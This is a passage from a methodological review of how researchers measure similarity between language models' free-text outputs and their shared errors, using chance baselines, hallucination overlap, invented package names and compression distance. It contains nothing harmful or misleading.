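The second alternative, KS, is named after the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions. For every possible distance, KS subtracts the share of expected distances up to that value from the share of observed distances up to it. The largest difference shows how well the distance measure separates related annotations from unrelated ones. Braylan and colleagues recommend KS for choosing a distance measure and sigma for reporting agreement. KS ranks the four measures in the table as earlier research on translation would predict, while alpha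 ranks counting word edits above BLEU and GLEU.

Sigma and KS make better use of the distances, but they keep alpha's baseline of unrelated items. This baseline suits human annotation, where researchers often worry that some people misunderstood the task or answered at random. It is much less useful for language models, because two models' answers to the same question will nearly always be closer to each other than to a response about something else.

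### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used responses to different prompts as their baseline when they studied how alike models' writing is. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto for a social media page. In the main analysis, 25 models each answered every prompt 50 times, with settings that allow plenty of random variation. The researchers measured the embedding similarity of the responses.

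A single model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model, from different companies, scored 0.82. Some responses shared long phrases, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues warned that combining several models may therefore not produce real variety.

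For comparison, responses paired at random from the whole collection, which almost always answer different prompts, had reported similarities of 0.1–0.2. A similarity of 0.8 looks extremely high next to these figures.

### Same prompt, different ideas

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that almost any two sensible answers to a prompt would score above that baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave them 43 models' responses to 50 of the prompts, which they reanalysed with the same embedding model. Pairs of responses to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, and only about one pair in 2,000 exceeded 0.8.

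But one of these pairs might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, much of their vocabulary and often a format, so they would be more similar than such a pair even if their writers had nothing in common. This baseline has the same fault as shuffling short answers between questions.

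Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. They found these pairs in two ways.

| | Groups based on embeddings | Ideas labelled by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts covered | 50 | 15 |
| Median similarity of different-idea pairs | 0.72 | 0.70 |
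| Pairs above 0.7 | 61% | 54% |
| Pairs above 0.8 | 32% | 20% |

For the first column, an algorithm grouped the responses by their embeddings, and the researchers compared only responses from different groups. This is partly circular, because the same embeddings determine both the groups and the similarities. The algorithm's groups were unusable for 34 prompts, so the researchers used another method that sorted the responses into five groups. With three or eight groups instead, the overall median stayed between 0.715 and 0.728. For the second column, the language model Claude Fable 5 read 100 responses to each prompt and sorted them by their core idea, without using embeddings. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their close agreement makes the figure of about 0.7 more credible.

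Some of the original effect survives this stricter comparison. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of response pairs exceeded 0.8 even with min-p sampling, a token-sampling method designed to increase variety. That share is 1.9 times the 32% in the first column and 3.1 times the 20% in the second. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than the original baseline suggested. However, the 61.2% comes from a test of how much single models repeat themselves, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models. These ratios are therefore weak evidence about how similar different models are.

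The averages of 0.71–0.82 for pairs of different models are more direct evidence on that question. The table uses the kappa form to rescale these averages and a similarity of 0.80. The second baseline, 0.71, is midway between the two medians for pairs with different ideas.

| Similarity | Rescaled against different prompts (0.11) | Rescaled against different ideas (0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.89 = 0.67 | 0 / 0.29 = 0 |
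| 0.80 | 0.69 / 0.89 = 0.78 | 0.09 / 0.29 = 0.31 |
| 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.89 = 0.80 | 0.11 / 0.29 = 0.38 |

This is only an illustration, because the similarities between models are averages, the baselines are medians, and the two studies used different sets of models and prompts. Still, it shows that the scores depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is responses to different prompts, even responses chosen for having different ideas score 0.67, which would just meet Krippendorff's minimum for acceptable agreement. The least similar pair of models in the original study scores about zero if the baseline is responses with different ideas.

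### One baseline does not fit every prompt

Prompts varied widely around the median of about 0.7. With the embedding-based groups, the typical similarity of different-idea pairs ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across the 50 prompts, and it exceeded 0.8 on 11 of them. A fixed cut-off of 0.8 therefore means something different on each prompt. For example, a similarity of 0.80 would rescale to 0.54 / 0.74 = 0.73 on the prompt with the lowest typical similarity and to −0.10 / 0.10 = −1 on the prompt with the highest.

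Small changes to a prompt can affect how similar the responses are. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, most of them newer, for metaphors about twelve topics. Their published figures imply an average similarity of 0.66 across all the responses to a prompt. When the prompt also told the model to write as a poet known for startling images, the average fell to 0.56. That drop is as large as the gap between 0.80 and the different-idea baseline, so a baseline needs to come from exactly the same prompts as the responses it corrects.

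This experiment was part of a second disagreement, about whether developers need to address the problem in training. Jiang and colleagues concluded that they do, because responses remained similar under min-p sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about other remedies, and that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers don't show that min-p increases variety.

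The poet prompt is a simple change that lowered measured similarity, but it is less clear that it produced more ideas. Among responses that the labelling model could sort, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and more responses fitted none of the recorded ideas. Part of the drop in similarity could therefore come from more varied wording.

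The score of 0.91 that Qiu and colleagues reported for embedding similarity between models also depends on a baseline of random pairs. The average distance was 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, so the score is

(0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91

Suppose responses with different ideas are 0.30 apart, which is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues found with another embedding model. Using that distance in place of 0.895 would lower the score to 0.124 / 0.199 = 0.62.

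### Independent writers sometimes have the same idea

Pairs of responses with different ideas are a stricter baseline than pairs from different prompts, but their similarity isn't what chance would produce. The researchers chose pairs with no idea in common, whereas two independent writers will sometimes think of the same thing. Excluding those coincidences is like setting the collision rate for short answers to zero.

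If two independent writers have the same idea with probability r, their expected similarity is

r × similarity of same-idea pairs + (1 − r) × similarity of different-idea pairs

The table shows how the rescaled value of 0.80 changes. It uses assumed similarities of 0.85 for pairs with the same idea and 0.71 for pairs with different ideas.

| Probability of the same idea | Baseline | 0.80 rescaled |
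|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.745 | 0.22 |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 0 |

The last row describes a prompt on which 80% of writers have the same idea, so two independent writers would share it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. On such a prompt, models with a similarity of 0.80 would be no more alike than independent writers.

In other ways, the different-idea baseline may be too high. All the responses came from language models, so the baseline includes any style that models share but people don't, and subtracting the baseline hides that shared style. Style alone seems to matter little when the topics differ. On different prompts, two responses from the same model had a median similarity of 0.111, compared with 0.109 for responses from different models. It is unknown whether a shared style matters more when the topic is the same. The baseline also rises if the labels are too fine, because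 "time is a river" and "time is a stream" would then count as different ideas.

### Is time a river?

The best-known example in the dispute shows why the rate of coincidence matters. Jiang and colleagues reported that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their responses formed only two clusters, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled a few examples themselves, then had Claude Fable 5 record what each response compared time to. Some responses contained several comparisons.

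| | 43 of the original models | 15 mostly newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,150 | 750 |
| River | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| Second most common comparison | Thief, 4.5% | Sculptor, 18.4% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 3.3% | 13.6% |

The second cluster largely disappears, but the responses are no less concentrated. Two random responses from the original models would both mention a river about 81% of the time (0.902 × 0.902). Schaeffer and colleagues accept this concentration but object to describing it as two clusters. They also found that time is an unusually strong example of it. Among their twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 68% of a sample of responses about time, but only 23% of those about nature.

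Embedding similarities barely reflect how concentrated the metaphors are. The newer models' 750 responses about time had an average similarity of about 0.70, even though four fifths of them mentioned a river. This average is almost the same as the median for pairs with different ideas on the other prompts, so someone who used that median as the baseline for the time metaphors would conclude that the models shared almost no ideas.

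### Counting models among the most similar responses

Jiang and colleagues also measured whether different models' responses mix together. For each prompt, they pooled all 1,250 responses from the 25 models and selected the 50 that were most similar to one another. On average, these 50 came from about eight models. They reasoned that all 50 would come from a single model if every model wrote in its own distinct way.

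Schaeffer and colleagues added the opposite extreme, in which a response's content does not depend on which model wrote it. Each of the 25 models contributed 50 of the 1,250 responses, so a random selection of 50 responses would miss any given model with a probability of about 0.125. Such a selection would therefore include 25 × 0.875 = 21.9 models on average.

Schaeffer and colleagues call this a rough guide, because the 50 most similar responses are not a random selection. But the figure would be exact if all the models drew their responses from the same distribution, since the selection ignores which model wrote each response. A count of eight is therefore good evidence that the models still differ. It doesn't show whether they are more alike than independent writers, because neither extreme describes independent writers.

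A count of 1, the lowest possible, can also mislead. If one model gave the same response all 50 times, it would fill the whole selection and the count would be 1, even if the other 24 models all wrote in exactly the same way. A proper baseline would be the count for 25 genuinely different writers. Measuring that with people would take 50 responses to the same prompt from each of 25 participants, and a person's fiftieth metaphor about time would probably be nothing like their first.

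### What a matched human sample would add

A simpler human baseline needs only one response per person. Participants would answer the same prompts as the models, with the same instructions on length, and researchers would use the same similarity measure to compare the human responses with each other. Coincidences would appear in the sample at their actual rate, so researchers would not have to guess the probability of a shared idea.

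The sample would also help explain the river metaphor, which goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. If 90% of people compared time to a river, the models would be writing as people do. If only 30% did, two people would both choose it 9% of the time, compared with 81% for two of the original models. For short answers, Ballestero and colleagues found that models are more uniform than people.

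Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses to three prompts through crowdsourcing. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't report the results as a baseline. Contamination of this kind makes the human baseline too high and hides part of the difference. Suppose that two people's responses have an average similarity of 0.70, two models' responses 0.80, and one of each 0.72. If models wrote 60% of the supposedly human responses, the measured baseline would be

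0.36 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.72 + 0.16 × 0.70 = 0.75

The models' similarity of 0.80 would then rescale to 0.21 instead of 0.33. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend using attention checks and verifying where each response came from. Supervised writing sessions without internet access would be safer but more expensive.

Even a clean sample of human responses would need careful interpretation, because people differ in how much they write, how well they spell and whether they use headings or lists. These differences could make human responses less similar to each other than models' responses, even if people had the same ideas just as often. Researchers should therefore report how often two responses share an idea as well as how similar they are. The results would also depend on who takes part. Poets, for example, would probably mention rivers less often than students in a hurry.

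To find out which models are unusually alike, researchers can compare each pair's similarity with the average between models on the same prompts, without a human sample. If that average were 0.76, the 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen model would rescale to (0.82 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.25, and a pair at 0.71 would score −0.21. As with short answers, this baseline cannot detect uniformity that all the models share.

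## What have free-text comparisons found, and do they predict shared failures?

Language models often fail on the same free-text questions, and some of the content they invent is identical. The main measurements of this overlap lack a proper chance baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of it is more than chance would produce. Similarity between two models' ordinary writing only weakly predicts their shared failures on other tasks, and the result depends on how researchers measure similarity.

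### Invented Rust packages

Programs in the Rust language often use add-on packages called crates. Language models sometimes refer to crates that don't exist. These errors are convenient for testing whether models make the same mistakes, because a program can check each name against a list of real crates. Shared inventions are also a security risk, because an attacker could publish malicious code under a name that several models invent. In Rust the risk is indirect, because mentioning a crate in the code doesn't download it unless the developer also lists it in a separate file.

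*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* gave 2,794 coding tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. The models' code contained 48,494 references to crates, 22% of which did not match any real crate. About half of the wrong references were names of real modules, which are named parts of a crate. For example, `thread` is a module in Rust's standard library, but the models treated it as a separate crate. Most of the other wrong names resembled the names of real crates, such as `httpresponse` for `http-response`.

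| | Module names | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by more than one model | 55% | 25% |
| Average Jaccard overlap between two models | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Highest overlap between two models | 0.50 | 0.21 |

If two models invent the same number of names, a Jaccard overlap of 0.44 means that 61% of each model's names also appear in the other's set, and an overlap of 0.16 means that 28% do.

The study gives no chance baseline for these figures. Suppose there is a fixed pool of tempting names, and each model independently produces a share f of them. The expected overlap is then about

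f² / (2f − f²) = f / (2 − f)

With f = 0.61, this is 0.44, so two unrelated models could reach the observed overlap if each misused 61% of the same pool of module names. That is conceivable because the standard library has a limited number of modules. Crate names can be misspelled in far more ways, so the lower overlap of 0.16 may be more surprising. However, 86% of these wrong names were within five character edits of a real crate name, and a third only lacked a hyphen, so two models that have learned the same real name could easily make the same mistake.

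The overlap also does not show how often two models fail on the same task. It compares the names that each model produced across the whole test, so `thread` counts as shared even if two models misused it on different tasks. The percentage of names that more than one model produced would tend to rise if the study included more models.

Some of the shared names may not be the models' errors. Five of the ten most common were `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll`, which are real Rust types with an extra "t" in front. The program that extracted the names probably misread a formatting character, which can happen, according to the study. If it did this with several models' code, it would have recorded shared errors that none of the models made.

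### Hallucinating on the same questions

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) compared 17 models on 827 Arabic questions with short answers. People checked every answer and marked it as a factual hallucination if it presented false information as fact. Admissions of ignorance and wrong answers that expressed uncertainty did not count. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of questions on which both hallucinated by the number on which at least one did.

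This measure counts the questions on which both models hallucinate, whether or not they give the same false answer. For example, one question asks when the iPhone 9 came out, although Apple never released one. If one model answers 2017 and another answers 2018, their overlap rises because both hallucinated. Even one model's false answers can vary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a model that gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at the same question.

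When each model answers once, CWA can't exceed the question overlap, because it counts only the shared failures where the models' answers match. In the 100-question example, the question overlap is 20/60 = 0.33 and CWA is 0.17.

The overlap also rises with the models' error rates. If two models with hallucination rates p₁ and p₂ fail independently, their expected overlap is p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂), the fraction in the baseline for CWA. Alansari and Luqman do not correct for this expected overlap, but it can be calculated from the rates they published. The last column shows the overlap corrected in the kappa form.

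| Pair of models | Hallucination rates | Overlap | Expected if independent | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B and Qwen3 235B | 61% and 59% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 reasoning | 65% and 53% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 58% and 55% | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% and 36% | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

The Claude models have the lowest overlap of these four pairs before the correction and the highest after it. Error rates alone can produce overlaps as high as those in the table. Noon and Jais, two Arabic models, hallucinated on 85% and 80% of the questions. If their hallucinations were independent, their overlap would still be 0.70, the same as for the Qwen pair.

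A low error rate limits overlap. GPT-5 hallucinated on 25% of the questions, so its overlap with Noon cannot exceed 25/85, or about 0.3. Alansari and Luqman describe GPT-5's hallucinations as more distinct from those of other models, but its low overlaps could come largely from its low error rate.

The choice of questions probably raised the overlaps too. The researchers tested 1,153 questions on the same 17 models and kept only the 327 on which at least three hallucinated, which removed questions that had misled only one or two models. They then wrote 500 more questions based on the patterns that had caused hallucinations. The correction for error rates does not account for this selection or for differences in question difficulty. The corrected overlaps show that models from the same family hallucinate on many of the same questions, but not that they hold the same false beliefs.

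### Giving the same wrong answer

*LLMs as a Jury* did compare the answers themselves. It had four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) answer every problem once, and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. The table shows the results for mathematics problems without answer options.

| Test | Problems | Panel's most common answer wrong | All four gave the same wrong answer |
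|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 26.6% | 4.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 43.3% | 0% |

On AIME, the panel got 26 of the 60 problems wrong, but its four models never all gave the same wrong answer. On GSM8K, which is much easier, about half of the panel's few errors were unanimous, though mistakes in the answer key could explain some of these.

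The figures for unanimous errors on MATH-500 are inconsistent. A rate of 0.4% would be two problems, but a case study in the same paper reports no unanimous errors among 530 mathematics problems. Either way, such errors were rare on this test.

The paper also predicted the rate of unanimous errors from the models' average accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and how concentrated their wrong answers were. On OlympiadBench, the predicted rate was 2.2%, about half the observed rate. Two of the three inputs already measure how alike the models' errors are, so the prediction is not a chance baseline. Comparing it with the observed rate tests whether a few averages can describe the panel, not whether the models share more errors than unrelated models would.

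Models from different developers had less correlated errors than three Qwen models on average, but not on most tests. The average correlation across five tests was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for the Qwen models and 0.47 for models from different developers. On three of the tests, the models from different developers had slightly more correlated errors than the Qwen models. Their lower average came from the other two, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The difference was largest on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

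### Errors in forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) correlated the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, which avoids having to match wrong answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. It was 0.78 on the 414 questions left after excluding those whose outcomes the models might have seen in training. For comparison, the paper cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters.

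A correlation this high can arise without any shared reasoning. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the events and choose probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2 (a variance of 0.04). If an error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, both forecasters' errors include the same outcome. If half the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 0.25, and the errors would have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. A fair human baseline would therefore need people's forecasts for the same questions.

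### Can ordinary writing predict shared failure?

Measuring shared failures directly requires questions with known answers. If models that write alike also fail alike, researchers could instead estimate the risk of shared failures from ordinary responses. Tieman and Markou tested this with 38 models. They collected 190,000 responses, 50 from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts from the Artificial Hivemind study. They then measured how differently the two models in each of the 703 pairs wrote.

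They measured shared failure with corrected CWA on ten separate benchmarks, including GSM8K, AIME, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. The measures of writing did not use the benchmark answers, so a relationship between those measures and shared failure could not come from comparing the same texts twice.

Accuracy could still create a misleading relationship between similar writing and shared errors, because more accurate models share more errors and might also write in similar ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that some wrong answers may be closer to the right one, which makes more accurate models more likely to give them. To account for accuracy, Tieman and Markou held fixed each pair's average accuracy and the difference between the two models' accuracies.

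The study compared two measures of writing. One is semantic distance, which is 1 minus the average embedding similarity between two models' responses to the same prompt. The other uses file compression.

### Normalised compression distance

A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. Normalised compression distance turns this saving into a score. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) is the compressed length of x followed by y, then

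distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose one response compresses to 400 bytes and another to 500. If they have nothing in common, compressing them together takes about 900 bytes, and the distance is (900 − 400) / 500 = 1. If the pair compresses to 700 bytes, the distance is 0.6. Two identical texts have a distance close to 0, because the second copy adds almost nothing to the compressed size.

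Tieman and Markou used the compressor PPMd, which predicts each byte (usually one character in English text) from the bytes before it. PPMd can therefore use repeated phrases, formatting and other regularities in the order of characters, without any representation of what the text means. To compare two models, Tieman and Markou paired each response from one with a response from the other to the same prompt, calculated the distance for each pair, and averaged the distances.

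### The byte-shuffling control

Compression distance also depends on which characters the responses contain and how often, regardless of their order. A model that uses many emojis or asterisks will differ from one that uses plain text even if their sentences are similar. Tieman and Markou separated this effect from differences in order:

1. They shuffled the bytes of each response at random 20 times. The shuffled versions have the same length and the same bytes as the original, but the words and their order are gone.
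2. They calculated the compression distance between the shuffled responses of each pair of models.
3. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line that predicts the original distance from the shuffled distance across the 703 pairs.
4. They subtracted the predicted distance from the original one and averaged the remainders over all prompts.

The compression residual is the original distance minus the distance predicted from the shuffled texts. It is positive if the order of the bytes in two models' responses differs more than predicted, and negative if it differs less. For example, a pair of Granite and Hermes models and a pair of GPT-5.6 and Grok models had nearly the same original distance, 0.675 and 0.678. The distances predicted from the shuffled texts were 0.722 for the first pair and 0.665 for the second, so their residuals were −0.047 and +0.013.

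Tieman and Markou call the residual a measure of "inferred generative-process diversity" because they expect the order of a text to reflect the process that generated it. They acknowledge that the residual cannot reveal the computations inside a model.

### The compression residual predicts shared failure, but weakly

Tieman and Markou ranked the pairs on each measure, removed the part of the ranking that the models' accuracies could predict, and correlated what remained. A negative correlation means pairs whose writing differs more share fewer failures. The table shows averages over the ten benchmarks, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them.

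| Measure of difference | Accuracy held fixed | Accuracy and the other measure held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.07) | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.25) |
| Compression residual | −0.15 (−0.25 to −0.05) | −0.22 (−0.31 to −0.12) |
| Original compression distance | 0.10 | – |
| Distance between shuffled texts | 0.15 | – |

With accuracy held fixed, semantic distance has no clear relationship with shared failure. The compression residual has the expected relationship, but it is weak. Correlations of −0.15 and −0.22 account for about 2% and 5% of the remaining variation in rank.

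The effect looks larger when the most and least similar pairs are compared. Corrected CWA averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the lowest compression residuals and 0.086 for those with the highest. It barely changed with semantic distance, from 0.141 to 0.139. These averages do not adjust for accuracy, but Tieman and Markou found a similar pattern when they adjusted for it. Even the pairs with the most different writing shared more failures than the baseline predicts.

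### Two measures of nearly the same thing

The compression residual has a correlation of 0.79 with semantic distance, so models that differ on one measure usually differ on the other. Holding one fixed while examining the other therefore leaves little variation to study. The standard formula for doing this is

adjusted correlation = (r_cf − r_sf × r_cs) / √((1 − r_sf²)(1 − r_cs²))

where c is the compression residual, s is semantic distance, f is shared failure, and each r is the correlation between two of them. With the published values, this gives

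(−0.148 + 0.019 × 0.789) / √(0.9996 × 0.377) = −0.22

The same formula gives 0.16 for semantic distance. The stronger result for compression follows from three correlations that Tieman and Markou had already reported, so it is not separate evidence. It is also sensitive to small changes. If the correlation between semantic distance and shared failure were −0.10, which is within its interval, instead of −0.02, the adjusted result for compression would be −0.11.

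The positive value for semantic distance describes only the part of semantic distance that the compression residual does not predict, so it does not mean that models whose answers differ more in meaning share more failures. The weak result for semantic distance could also come partly from the embedding model. Tieman and Markou used a small one, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. In the study by Nam and colleagues, that model hardly matched experts' judgements of comments on mathematical reasoning.

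### Results that depend on the controls

Without the shuffling control, a researcher would conclude that pairs with more different text share slightly more failures, because the original compression distance has the opposite relationship with shared failure to the residual. Tieman and Markou argue that this is why the control is necessary. The residual is almost uncorrelated with the shuffled distance (−0.05), so its negative relationship with failure is not simply the shuffled distance with its sign reversed. But the conclusion depends on accepting this way of separating order from the other properties of a text.

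The result also depends on how the analysis adjusts for accuracy. The correlation for the compression residual was only −0.03 with a straight-line adjustment on the original accuracy scores, −0.11 with a curved adjustment, and −0.14 with ranks. Tieman and Markou prefer ranks because the relationship between accuracy and shared failure is not a straight line. This is reasonable, but the effect needs confirmation on new models because it nearly disappears under a simpler adjustment.

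Other choices mattered less. Two related distance formulas gave adjusted correlations of −0.21, compared with −0.22 for the main formula. Three other compression programs ranked the pairs similarly in a smaller test with 16 models, but Tieman and Markou did not repeat the analysis of shared failures with them.

The adjusted correlation for compression was negative on all ten benchmarks. This is less conclusive than ten separate studies, because every benchmark used the same 38 models, and an unusual selection of models could shift all ten results. The intervals in the table reflect differences between benchmarks, not the choice of models. When Tieman and Markou resampled the models, the interval excluded zero on only four benchmarks.

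### Why the result may not carry over to free text

The study compared the models' writing using free text, but it measured their failures on ten benchmarks. Eight of these have fixed options for at least some questions, and the other two ask for numbers. The study therefore does not show whether models that write differently also make different false claims in essays or advice. Corrected CWA also cannot separate shared blind spots from a shared tendency to give particular wrong answers, so the compression residual could be related to either.

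The evidence is observational, so it does not show that different writing causes different errors. Models from the same developer may write alike and share errors because they learned from similar data. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Tieman and Markou did not hold the developer fixed. If similar training data explains the result, teaching one of the models a new writing style would increase the compression distance but leave the shared errors in place.

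The residual may also be better at identifying unusual models than at finding good pairs. About 59% of the variation in compression distance comes from individual models that tend to be close to, or far from, all the others. A model with an unusual style could be far from every other model and also share few errors with them. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel of models chosen for their different writing makes fewer mistakes. Such a test would need to compare that panel with others of the same size and accuracy. For free text, it would also need to check whether the models made the same false claims.
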